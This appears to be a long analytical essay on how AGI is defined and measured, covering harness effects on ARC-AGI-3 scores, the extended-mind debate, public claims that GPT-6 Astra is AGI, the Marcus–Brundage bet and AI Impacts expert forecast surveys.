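In the Standard harness, the model's visible notes carry over to the next move but its private reasoning does not, so it has to write down anything it will need later. When OpenAI examined the official harness in July, it also found that the oldest messages dropped out once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so the limit holds about 42 boards. Even the shortest games that Fox and colleagues' agents completed consistently took more than 150 moves.

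The Provider Adapter sends the model's private reasoning back with each new request, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets long, the adapter compacts it instead of discarding the beginning.

Retaining earlier information can matter more than reasoning effort. In a hypothetical game, a model steps on a red tile on move 15, and a door opens on the far side of the board. On move 90, it reaches another red tile. If it recorded what happened, it hardly needs to think. If it didn't, and the old board is no longer in its context, no amount of thinking will recover the information. It has to experiment again, which uses up moves and lowers its score. This is how Astra could score 96.7% with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter, but 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

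With effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to retain, so most of the gain in that row probably comes from a better record of the game. In the Standard column, the "none" setting scored twice as high as the "low" setting. ARC Prize does not explain this, but it may be because a model that cannot think privately does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

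ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance. The differences between the columns, which range from 36 to 81 points, are much too large to be chance. The better runs also cost less, but Astra's run that scored 99.9% still cost about $340 a game, compared with about $18 for each game a human tester solved.

OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. On the public games, retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. The model spent less time on each move because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra have since confirmed the effect on games that OpenAI did not choose.

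Both results are easy to misquote. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the 30.2% is for the semi-private games. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

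### Agents that write their own tools

Other harnesses let the model run code. The simplest is PRO-LONG, which Fox and colleagues developed at Duke University. After every move, the harness adds the board, the move and the result to a text file, without summarising or deleting anything. The file can grow to more than 320,000 lines. The model reads only small parts of it, which it finds by searching for words or writing short programs.

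On the public games, with a limit of 500 moves per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% as an ordinary coding agent and 41.2% with the log. Fox and colleagues then removed tools to see which ones mattered. When the agent had the log but could only read files, it scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, then adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and adding the ability to write and edit files brought it to the full 41.2%. The complete log therefore helped little until the model could analyse it with code. For example, one agent wrote a simulation of a game, replayed every recorded move through it, and corrected its idea of the rules where the simulation and the log disagreed.

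ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG but did not publish a score. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It added a second when it discovered how combat worked, a third to predict where patrols would go, and a fourth to check its predictions against the board. The harness had supplied a log and somewhere to run code, while Astra worked out what programs it needed and wrote them.

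Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, has an even more dramatic self-reported result. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level using the toolkit and wrote 734 scripts along the way, about 29 per game. The 25 games match the public set, but the developers compare their result with the 30.16% that Opus 5 scored on the semi-private games. They also present the toolkit as the minimal harness that their customers use every day, but the version they tested was built on PRO-LONG, whose designers had ARC-AGI-3 in mind.

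These results depend on the model as well as the tools. With the same log, tools and limit of 500 moves, Fox and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 reached 60.1%, counting its best result from five attempts at each game, while Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 82.1% with only two attempts. Changing either the model or the harness alone changes the score, so it makes little sense to ask how many of Astra's 99.9 points come from the model, as if the two contributions could be added together.

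### What ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about

ARC Prize now uses the two harnesses to answer separate questions. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize plans to publish both results from now on.

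*ARC-AGI-3* originally excluded harnesses from official scores on the grounds that AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". The designers had good reason to do so, because a harness that helps in one game may not help in another. They hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested them on the rest. In a version of one game, the Duke team's harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had recorded, which is not evidence of general intelligence.

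Before ARC Prize drew its distinction, OpenAI had already said that "evals rarely measure models in isolation". A test also measures the prompt, the settings and the harness. Discarding a model's reasoning after each move is a choice about the test setup, and OpenAI points out that ChatGPT and Codex don't do this. Even a harness that treats every model identically can suit some models better than others, depending on how their developers trained them.

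This is right, but some harnesses are more informative than others. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, suggested a reasonable boundary in his response to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he objects to harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This boundary allows retained reasoning and compaction but clearly excludes the recorded human moves.

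TNW objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. But the same article acknowledges that any developer can use the features in question, which weakens the objection. The assembled system is the better guide to what Astra can do at work, though the Standard score is more useful for comparing OpenAI's model with Anthropic's.

The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1 model. It would have counted as outside help in 2022 and as part of the model in 2024.

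A score achieved without a harness can still depend on training for the test, which is harder to see than instructions in a harness. Opus 5 came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. These results only suggest that Opus 5 was trained on similar puzzles, since nobody outside Anthropic knows what was in the training data.

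### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have been arguing about a similar boundary in people since at least 1998, when Andy Clark and David Chalmers published *The Extended Mind*. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and goes too. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the same role as her memory.

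They based this on what philosophers now call the parity principle, which holds that a process we would readily call part of thinking if it happened inside the head is also part of thinking when it happens outside. But they didn't want every library book to count as part of its reader's mind. Otto's notebook differs because he always has it with him, can easily find things in it and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the entries himself, after accepting them as true.

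Astra's retained reasoning meets these conditions fairly well. The model produced it, the harness supplies it before every move, and the model relies on it without checking. A file of notes meets them if the agent reliably opens it, but less clearly if the agent sometimes doesn't. Web search usually doesn't meet them, because the agent neither wrote the pages nor accepted their contents. Clark and Chalmers were doubtful about the internet for similar reasons.

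The parity principle also supports OpenAI's complaint about the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* stresses that people and AI systems received the same information. But a person who decides to try the left-hand door still remembers why after pressing a key. Keeping a plan in mind between moves is ordinary memory, which people wouldn't normally call a tool. On this view, the Provider Adapter restored something that every human tester had.

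The best-known critics of Clark and Chalmers are Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who set out their case in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work. They accept that people depend heavily on notebooks and pencils, but deny that this makes them part of the mind. A mathematician may need a pencil to solve a problem, but the pencil still doesn't think. They argue that it is a mistake to infer that something is part of a process because it interacts with that process. In their view, thinking also requires states that have meaning in their own right, and the ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people have agreed how to read it.

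Clark replied that interaction alone had never been his argument. What matters is the role that the notebook plays in guiding what Otto does.

Adams and Aizawa's warning is useful for judging agents. If a model passes a sum to a calculator and gets the right answer, that does not show that the model can do arithmetic. Their requirement about meaning is less helpful. Many critics of language models doubt that anything inside the model has meaning in its own right, and if they are correct, neither the model nor its notes meets the requirement.

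Most definitions of AGI don't require settling this dispute. One can say that a mathematician with a pencil can solve the problem even if the pencil doesn't think. The dispute matters mainly for cognitive-profile definitions, because they treat memory as an ability that a system either has or lacks.

### Do stored notes count as memory?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says it matters whether a system can learn from a user and adapt, but not whether it does so through its weights, a scratchpad or something else. He is responding to a question in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* about whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously or whether writing things down might be enough. He adds that two years earlier, people in the field would have expected agents to need very long contexts, but a scratchpad and a shorter context went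 "unreasonably far". OpenAI sells agents that work this way, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

An experiment by Fox and colleagues gives him some support. They had agents play five games in a row of NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game that can take more than 10,000 moves and ends permanently when the character dies. Agents with PRO-LONG could search a log that included their earlier deaths. The log made only a modest difference in the first game, but over all five, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with it and 13.5% without it. The score estimates how often a human player who got that far would go on to win. Both versions had five attempts, so the log must have helped. But all five games used the same random seed, so some of what the agent learned may have been the layout of one dungeon.

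Otto's notebook could hold every address in New York, but he could not learn to play the saxophone from it. Dwarkesh Patel has complained that many skills at work can't be learned from written instructions either. On this view, notes can replace memory for facts and events but not for skills.

Programs complicate this distinction. Astra's patrol solver is a file, like a note, but running it does something that Astra could do only slowly and unreliably by reasoning. An agent that saved and reused its programs would be storing skills outside its weights. This works for skills that the agent can express exactly, such as finding a route through a maze or converting yen to dollars, but is much less promising for judging which joke will amuse an audience.

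It seems fair to count stored notes as memory if the agent reliably writes down what matters and finds it when needed, which is a demanding condition. The AI in the San Francisco shop could presumably have stored a note about the rent, but the note would have helped only if something had prompted the AI to look on the right day. How much credit the agent deserves also depends on who decides what to save. In PRO-LONG, the harness records everything automatically. When Fox and colleagues deleted the agent's own files after every call, its score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%, so the agent's choices about what to write down had contributed almost nothing.

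### General ability without a general agent

If tools can count as part of a system, the system might not need a general agent at its centre. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people should picture advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than as one machine with broad abilities and its own goals. Each service would have a limited job, such as translating documents, designing circuits or checking proofs. Some would develop new services when someone had a task that the existing ones couldn't do.

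Drexler used the term "comprehensive AI services" for a collection of AI services that could eventually do any task, including learning new ones, though no single service would be general. He also thought this approach would be safer, because a service that translates documents, for example, would not pursue goals beyond the translation.

Drexler's account fits some of what happened in the maze game. Astra's route finder was a narrow program with one purpose. However, a single model identified the need for it, wrote it, used it and checked the results. Drexler expected generality to be spread across a whole industry of services, but here it was largely in that one model. Sub-agents don't change this much, since they are often further runs of the same model with different instructions.

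A true collection of narrow services could meet the Charter's definition, but it would have more trouble with jobs like running the shop. One service might pay the rent and another might answer requests for leave, but something has to check each request against the staff rota. Drexler could add a coordination service. If that service could deal with whatever came up, it would look very much like the general agent he wanted to avoid. If it couldn't, people would have to coordinate the services, and the collection would not be highly autonomous.

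He could reply that large companies divide coordination among many people with limited roles, none of whom has to understand everything. That may be true of AI services too, but companies depend on employees who can step outside their roles when something unexpected happens.

### Four tests for an agent

In practice, whether to credit an agent with an ability that involves tools depends mostly on the circumstances. Four tests help, but they can give different answers for the same agent.

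One test is whether the agent uses the same harness for all its tasks, as a person uses the same mind to do the accounts and to deal with a difficult client. Astra does well on this test in the Provider Adapter, since OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT and Codex. PRO-LONG worked on both ARC-AGI-3 and NetHack, which is some evidence of generality, though both are games. But the Remote Labor Index, METR and ARC Prize all use different harnesses, so combining an AI's highest scores from them describes a system that nobody has assembled. If a person has to choose the right harness for each job, that person supplies part of the generality.

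Another test is who wrote the part that solves the problem. ARC Prize's replay harness is at one extreme, because people supplied every move. Astra's patrol solver is at the other, because Astra wrote it after discovering that there were patrols. Harnesses with strategies that people worked out in advance fall in between. WorldModeler, a rival to PRO-LONG, has about 600 lines of instructions to build and update a simulation of each game. PRO-LONG has about 30 lines, none of them about simulations, but models build them anyway. With GPT-5.5, WorldModeler scored 45.1% on the public games and PRO-LONG scored 41.2%, so the additional human guidance added at most four points.

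Human guidance can even make a model perform worse. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had painstakingly written "skills", instructions that show its models the right way to do things at the company. He said a number of these are now "net negative" for Astra, because it finds better methods without them. Brockman gave no figures, and he was promoting a new model, but his remark fits the results for PRO-LONG. It also suggests that harnesses provide two kinds of help. Stronger models seem to need less advice about how to do a task, but Astra still gained 36 points at maximum effort from a better record of what it had already done.

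A high score doesn't guarantee that the AI devised the method. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with a program that runs offline. The entrants built their systems for this competition, so they deserve much of the credit. This score is for the hidden competition games and isn't directly comparable with Astra's.

What persists between tasks also matters. In Fox and colleagues' experiments, agents started every ARC-AGI-3 game with an empty workspace, without the programs they had written for earlier games. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps notes only for the length of a game. A score of 99.9% therefore shows how quickly Astra can learn a new game, but not whether it would be better at its fiftieth game than at its first. The human testers, by contrast, tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, so by the last one they could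 have picked up general tricks, such as testing every key first. An agent that kept a library of its own programs and used it to learn faster each month would deserve more credit than one that had to start over with each task.

The last test is how well a person would do with the same tools. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can beat a grandmaster by copying moves from a chess program. Almost anyone could win this way, so the win is evidence of the program's skill rather than the player's. If an ordinary person with an agent's tools would do as well as the agent, most of the agent's success comes from the tools.

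Nobody has run this comparison for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize notes that its testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and therefore treats PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. A scratch pad would probably have helped most testers. Python would have helped only those who could program, and they would have needed longer than the 20 to 30 minutes ARC Prize allowed for each game. The average adult probably wouldn't match Astra's results with these tools, because the tools don't contain the solutions.

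The comparison is easier to make for office work. An employee who totals travel spending already has a spreadsheet program, and no employer would test her without it. The expenses agent should have one too, so that any difference in their results comes only from whether each notices that some amounts are in yen.

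## Who has said that AGI has arrived, and by what standard?

Several prominent people have said that AGI is already here. The first did so in 2023, before agents could work reliably for hours at a time. Some set out a standard and argued that a system met it, but others gave no standard, including the head of Nvidia, whose announcement in September 2026 had 10 million views by the next morning.

### The first declarations

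In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in the Noema magazine essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" that chatbots such as ChatGPT were already AGI. Their standard was breadth, because earlier programs did one job each, while these models could discuss almost any topic in many languages and follow instructions for tasks they had not been trained to do. They conceded that the models made many mistakes, but compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was general-purpose even though later machines far outdid it.

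If generality and skill are separate, as Musser holds, this claim is hard to refute, but its standard is low. Google DeepMind's scale put chatbots of that period at "Emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, so an employer would learn very little from hearing them called AGI.

The economist Tyler Cowen declared OpenAI's o3 to be AGI on his blog the day it came out in April 2025. He dismissed benchmarks and suggested that readers ask the model lots of questions, then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who had never decided what would impress them. However, a conversation mainly tests knowledge and reasoning. It can't show whether a system could do a month's work, and someone who asks different questions may reach the opposite conclusion.

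In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that current language models have human-level intelligence. Their standard did not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. Part of their evidence was a 2025 Turing test in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

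Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They point out that much weaker chatbots have fooled judges with conversational tricks, and argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In one experiment they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence about a source was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

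That important difference is one of behaviour, so a test that scored confidence along with the ratings would have detected it. The experiment is therefore a better argument for broader tests than for giving up on judging systems by what they do.

### Huang's billion-dollar company

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has twice declared that AGI has arrived, first on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026. According to Gulf News' *‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’*, Fridman's proposed standard was an AI that could start and run a company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said he thought we had achieved it, and pointed out that Fridman had not said the company had to last "forever". He mentioned OpenClaw, an open-source platform on which many agents work together, and imagined agents creating an app that became hugely popular for a while. He claimed only that this now seemed possible, not that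 any agent had done it.

The result of the test depends partly on investors, because a company is worth whatever they will pay for it, and in a boom they may pay a billion dollars for one with no future.

Huang also conceded that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were 0%, as R&D World reports. If he is right, the agents lack something that groups of people have, because 100,000 people would probably include some who could start a lasting company and many who could work for it. His estimate doesn't show that a single agent falls short of a single human, since hardly any individual person could build Nvidia either.

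### What Brockman said about Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer in spring 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years. According to R&D World, he thought it would still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task a person does with a computer.

His September remarks about GPT-6 Astra come from two occasions that are easy to confuse. In the Stratechery interview, before the launch, he said that "in some ways" we are "into the AGI era now". He would not say whether the previous model, Astra or the next one had started it, but he thought AI would cross most people's threshold with one of the three.

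TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Brockman's stronger statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there". AGI Society credits it to the Stratechery interview, but it isn't in the transcript. Brockman appears to have said it at a press briefing on 3 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that he told journalists almost the same thing, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he expressed this belief at the briefing.

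At the briefing he left others to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he also said it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, the answer was that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

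Brockman was therefore giving a personal opinion, and OpenAI made no official declaration. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, though he allowed that it was "sort of" here. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports that he saw no significance in declaring that AGI had arrived.

Brockman's main evidence was Astra's ability to operate a computer through its screen, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than a person. That is the right kind of evidence for the standard he had described in the spring, but the results don't clearly meet it. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with near-perfect scores on hard mathematics, unfamiliar games and the exploitation of software flaws. OpenAI's scores for agent work, listed by AGI Society, are much lower, at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test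 of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. An agent that fails more than a quarter of the tasks on such a test still falls short of being able to do almost anything on a computer, unless most people would fail the same tasks.

TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work. GDPval is the closest thing OpenAI has to a measure of its Charter's definition of AGI, so readers had less evidence for checking Astra against that definition than they had for earlier models. The omission does not mean that Astra scored badly.

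### Huang again, then Forrester

On 6 September Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he gave no definition and that most of the post was about the Nvidia chips behind the model. He did not mention billion-dollar companies this time. He had said in March that we had already achieved AGI, and he did not explain how it could then arrive in September.

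Forrester, a research and advisory firm, then also declared that AGI had arrived, saying that Astra met criteria the firm had published in August 2025. It criticised Huang for offering marketing instead of measurement. No equally prominent declaration seems to have followed by late November.

### Replies from researchers

On 10 September AGI Society published its comparison of Astra with older and newer tests of general intelligence. These range from Turing's imitation game to the Coffee Test, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee, and include measures of robotics and autonomous driving. The comparison shows that few of these tests had been tried with Astra. It has only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks a machine to create something that its designers cannot account for.

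AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. The proof may be strong evidence of where OpenAI's research is heading, but Astra did not discover it.

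Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, since a single failure would be enough. But if one trivial failure rules out AGI, a machine could surpass people at nearly everything and still not qualify. A more useful question is whether the failures would stop it from doing things that most adults can do.

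Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argues that no definition of AGI is stable enough to support the claim about Astra, and concludes that Astra has not achieved AGI. But if she is right about the definitions, the claim is undecided rather than false.

ARC Prize, whose test supplied the most quoted evidence for Astra, said that the model showed meaningful progress but that the organization was not claiming it was AGI. The test's games are closed and predictable, as Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* notes, whereas an office client may change her mind halfway through a project.

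### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, one of the authors of the reply to Chen and colleagues, answered Huang within hours. He complained that Huang had given neither a definition nor evidence, and pointed to a test he had written with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks as the terms of a bet on 30 December 2024. They expected ordinary adults to manage four of them, experts two, and only the most accomplished people the other four, apparently in this order:

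| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer questions about the characters in a new novel; write engaging obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most accomplished people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

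Brundage wins if a panel of judges finds that AI could do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The systems may be somewhat tailored to each task, using perhaps $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's time, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus would pay $2,000 to charity if he lost, and Brundage $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% confident of winning (20,000/22,000) for the bet to be worth taking. At one point, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

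Passing requires eight of the ten tasks, including at least two of the last four, and so at least one book, screenplay or discovery of prize-winning quality. An average adult would manage about four. Marcus and Brundage agreed that a pass would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but a fail is not evidence against it, because nearly everyone alive would fail too.

Diario TI reports that Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two of the ten tasks. If he is right, Astra would fail at least two of the four that he and Brundage expected of ordinary adults, which is a bigger problem for anyone who calls it AGI than the low total. But nobody had put Astra through the test, and Marcus may have been too strict about some tasks. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it is at least close to handling new video games, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

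Progress since then has been fastest in mathematics. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes Ars Technica as saying the proof "seems to be solid". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

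This is encouraging for Brundage on the last task, although the bet's clarified rules suggest testing a system on 20 papers from different areas and requiring it to succeed on all of them. The Nobel-calibre task is harder to judge, because it allows little or no human involvement and a professional mathematician worked on this proof. Mowshowitz also thinks AI is still remarkably bad at writing. If that remains true through 2027, AI will fail the book and screenplay tasks, and Brundage will need all eight of the others.

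### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition. Forrester says that sceptics keep moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that enthusiasts have weakened a term that once meant flexible ability in unfamiliar situations. The best way to check is to compare the definitions people wrote in advance with what they said afterwards.

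Forrester defined AGI in an August 2025 report for its clients and has since restated the definition publicly. It describes AGI as software that independently pursues goals "across domains" by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. The report also divided AGI into four stages. The first, "competent AGI", is effective within a specific domain under close supervision and carries out related tasks over several days.

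In September 2026 Forrester judged that Astra had learned new skills within a single session and written its own tools, but had barely passed the threshold on two of the three abilities. It called collaboration the weak point. It still declared that AGI had arrived, because Astra met the first of its stages. Forrester says it had already published those stages, so it has not obviously changed its standard afterward.

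Under Forrester's original standard, the first stage of AGI does not meet Forrester's own definition of AGI, because a system that works in one domain under close supervision does not act independently across domains. Most people would call such a system narrow. The evidence was also thin, since it came largely from one set of games and did not show Astra carrying out related tasks for days. Forrester said that AGI had come a year earlier than anyone thought possible, but its own forecast for the first stage was 2026 to 2030.

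Marcus's record is mixed. Forrester complains that Marcus helped write the cognitive-profile definition published by Hendrycks and colleagues, then shifted to the harder ten tasks. But his bet on those tasks came ten months before that definition and 20 months before Astra, so he did not invent a harder test after seeing the results.

Over a longer period, however, Marcus has raised his standard. In 2022 he asked for three tasks out of five, and in his bet with Brundage he asked for eight out of ten. Part of the change, according to the bet's introduction, is that the tasks came from two earlier essays, one about AGI and the other about matching leading humans. Forrester is therefore right that several of them go beyond AGI. But Marcus and Brundage also made the test easier in one respect by dropping physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

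ARC Prize has been the most consistent in its standard for AGI. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC test in December 2024, François Chollet wrote that passing it was not the same as achieving AGI. He said we would know that AGI had arrived when it became impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under this standard, new and harder versions of the test are the way to find out whether such tasks still exist, so they don't move the goalposts. The standard also commits ARC Prize to saying that AGI is here if its designers try hard to find another such task and can't.

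Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing when they present the economic definition as a recent departure from a meaning that had been stable for years. In 1997 Gubrud defined AGI partly by whether a machine could take a person's place in industrial or military operations, and Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005. Their emphasis on learning and unfamiliar situations does match what Pennachin and Goertzel meant by AGI, so enthusiasts who rely on a fixed set of test scores have dropped an early meaning of the term, though it was never the only one.

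### What the speakers stand to gain

Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, and OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Huang's post was a reply to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built the data centre there where Astra was trained. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh says it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI can also use the term without starting a contractual dispute, because its agreement with Microsoft no longer depends on it. Forrester ended its declaration by inviting clients to book a session about what AGI means for their plans.

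Critics have interests too, though usually smaller ones. Marcus has spent decades arguing that this kind of AI has deep flaws, and both his reputation and his $2,000 are tied to that view. ARC Prize runs a test that matters most while AGI has not been reached.

Financial interests don't settle whether Astra is AGI. Astra would fail the same tasks if Huang owned no shares, and a sceptic with books to sell may still be right about which tasks it fails. The Next Web also makes this point about Huang. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that investors were unmoved by his announcement, though this may be because they already expected Astra's abilities.

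People's interests have more effect on what they choose to show. A company can pick its best benchmarks for a launch page and decide who tries the model first. Marcus complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that enthusiasts got early access and sceptics did not. Independent tests, such as ARC Prize's runs of Astra with two harnesses, are the obvious remedy.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest also deserve extra weight. Huang's 0% is more informative than his announcement that AGI had arrived, because a higher number would have served his interest. Marcus called Astra impressive and said it seemed to be a genuine advance. This went less against his interest than it might have, because he also thought the way Astra built explicit models of the games vindicated the approach he had recommended for years.

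## How far does the definition move the forecast date?

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to outperform people, asking some about every task and others about every occupation. The combined forecasts were a 50% chance by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation. Both groups came from the same pool, so the 69-year difference must come almost entirely from the questions.

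### Every task or every occupation

The 2,778 respondents had published work in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the full wording of both questions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists once it is possible to build machines that do the work of every occupation "better and more cheaply" than people. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

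AI Impacts assigned the questions at random to groups of different sizes, and received HLMI forecasts from 1,714 people and forecasts of full automation from 774. Half of the respondents estimated how likely the milestone was within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047.

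The date when the average probability reaches 50% can differ from the date the middle respondent would give. Suppose five people put the chance of a milestone by 2050 at 90%, 80%, 60%, 5% and 5%. Three of the five think it more likely than not, but the average is 48%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% only after 2050. A minority who expect full automation to take centuries can therefore make its forecast date decades later.

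AI Impacts has found the same pattern in all four of its surveys.

| Survey taken in | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported that full automation was 122 years away. The 2024 results come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published them in September 2026, but 1,580 researchers had answered the survey in December 2024, before agents could reliably work for hours at a time. The survey also probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found researchers to survey.

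The gap in years has narrowed since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. Full automation was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016, 3.9 times in 2023, and 4.1 times in 2024.

### Why the gap is puzzling

Occupations consist largely of tasks. If machines can do every task that a nurse does, better and more cheaply, they can presumably do a nurse's job. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after it if combining tasks into a job takes extra skill. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why researchers expect full automation so much later than HLMI, but they suggest several reasons.

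The HLMI question began with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about full automation did not, so some respondents may have allowed for a war or an economic collapse when answering it. This could explain part of the gap, but it could explain most of it only if respondents thought such a disaster quite likely.

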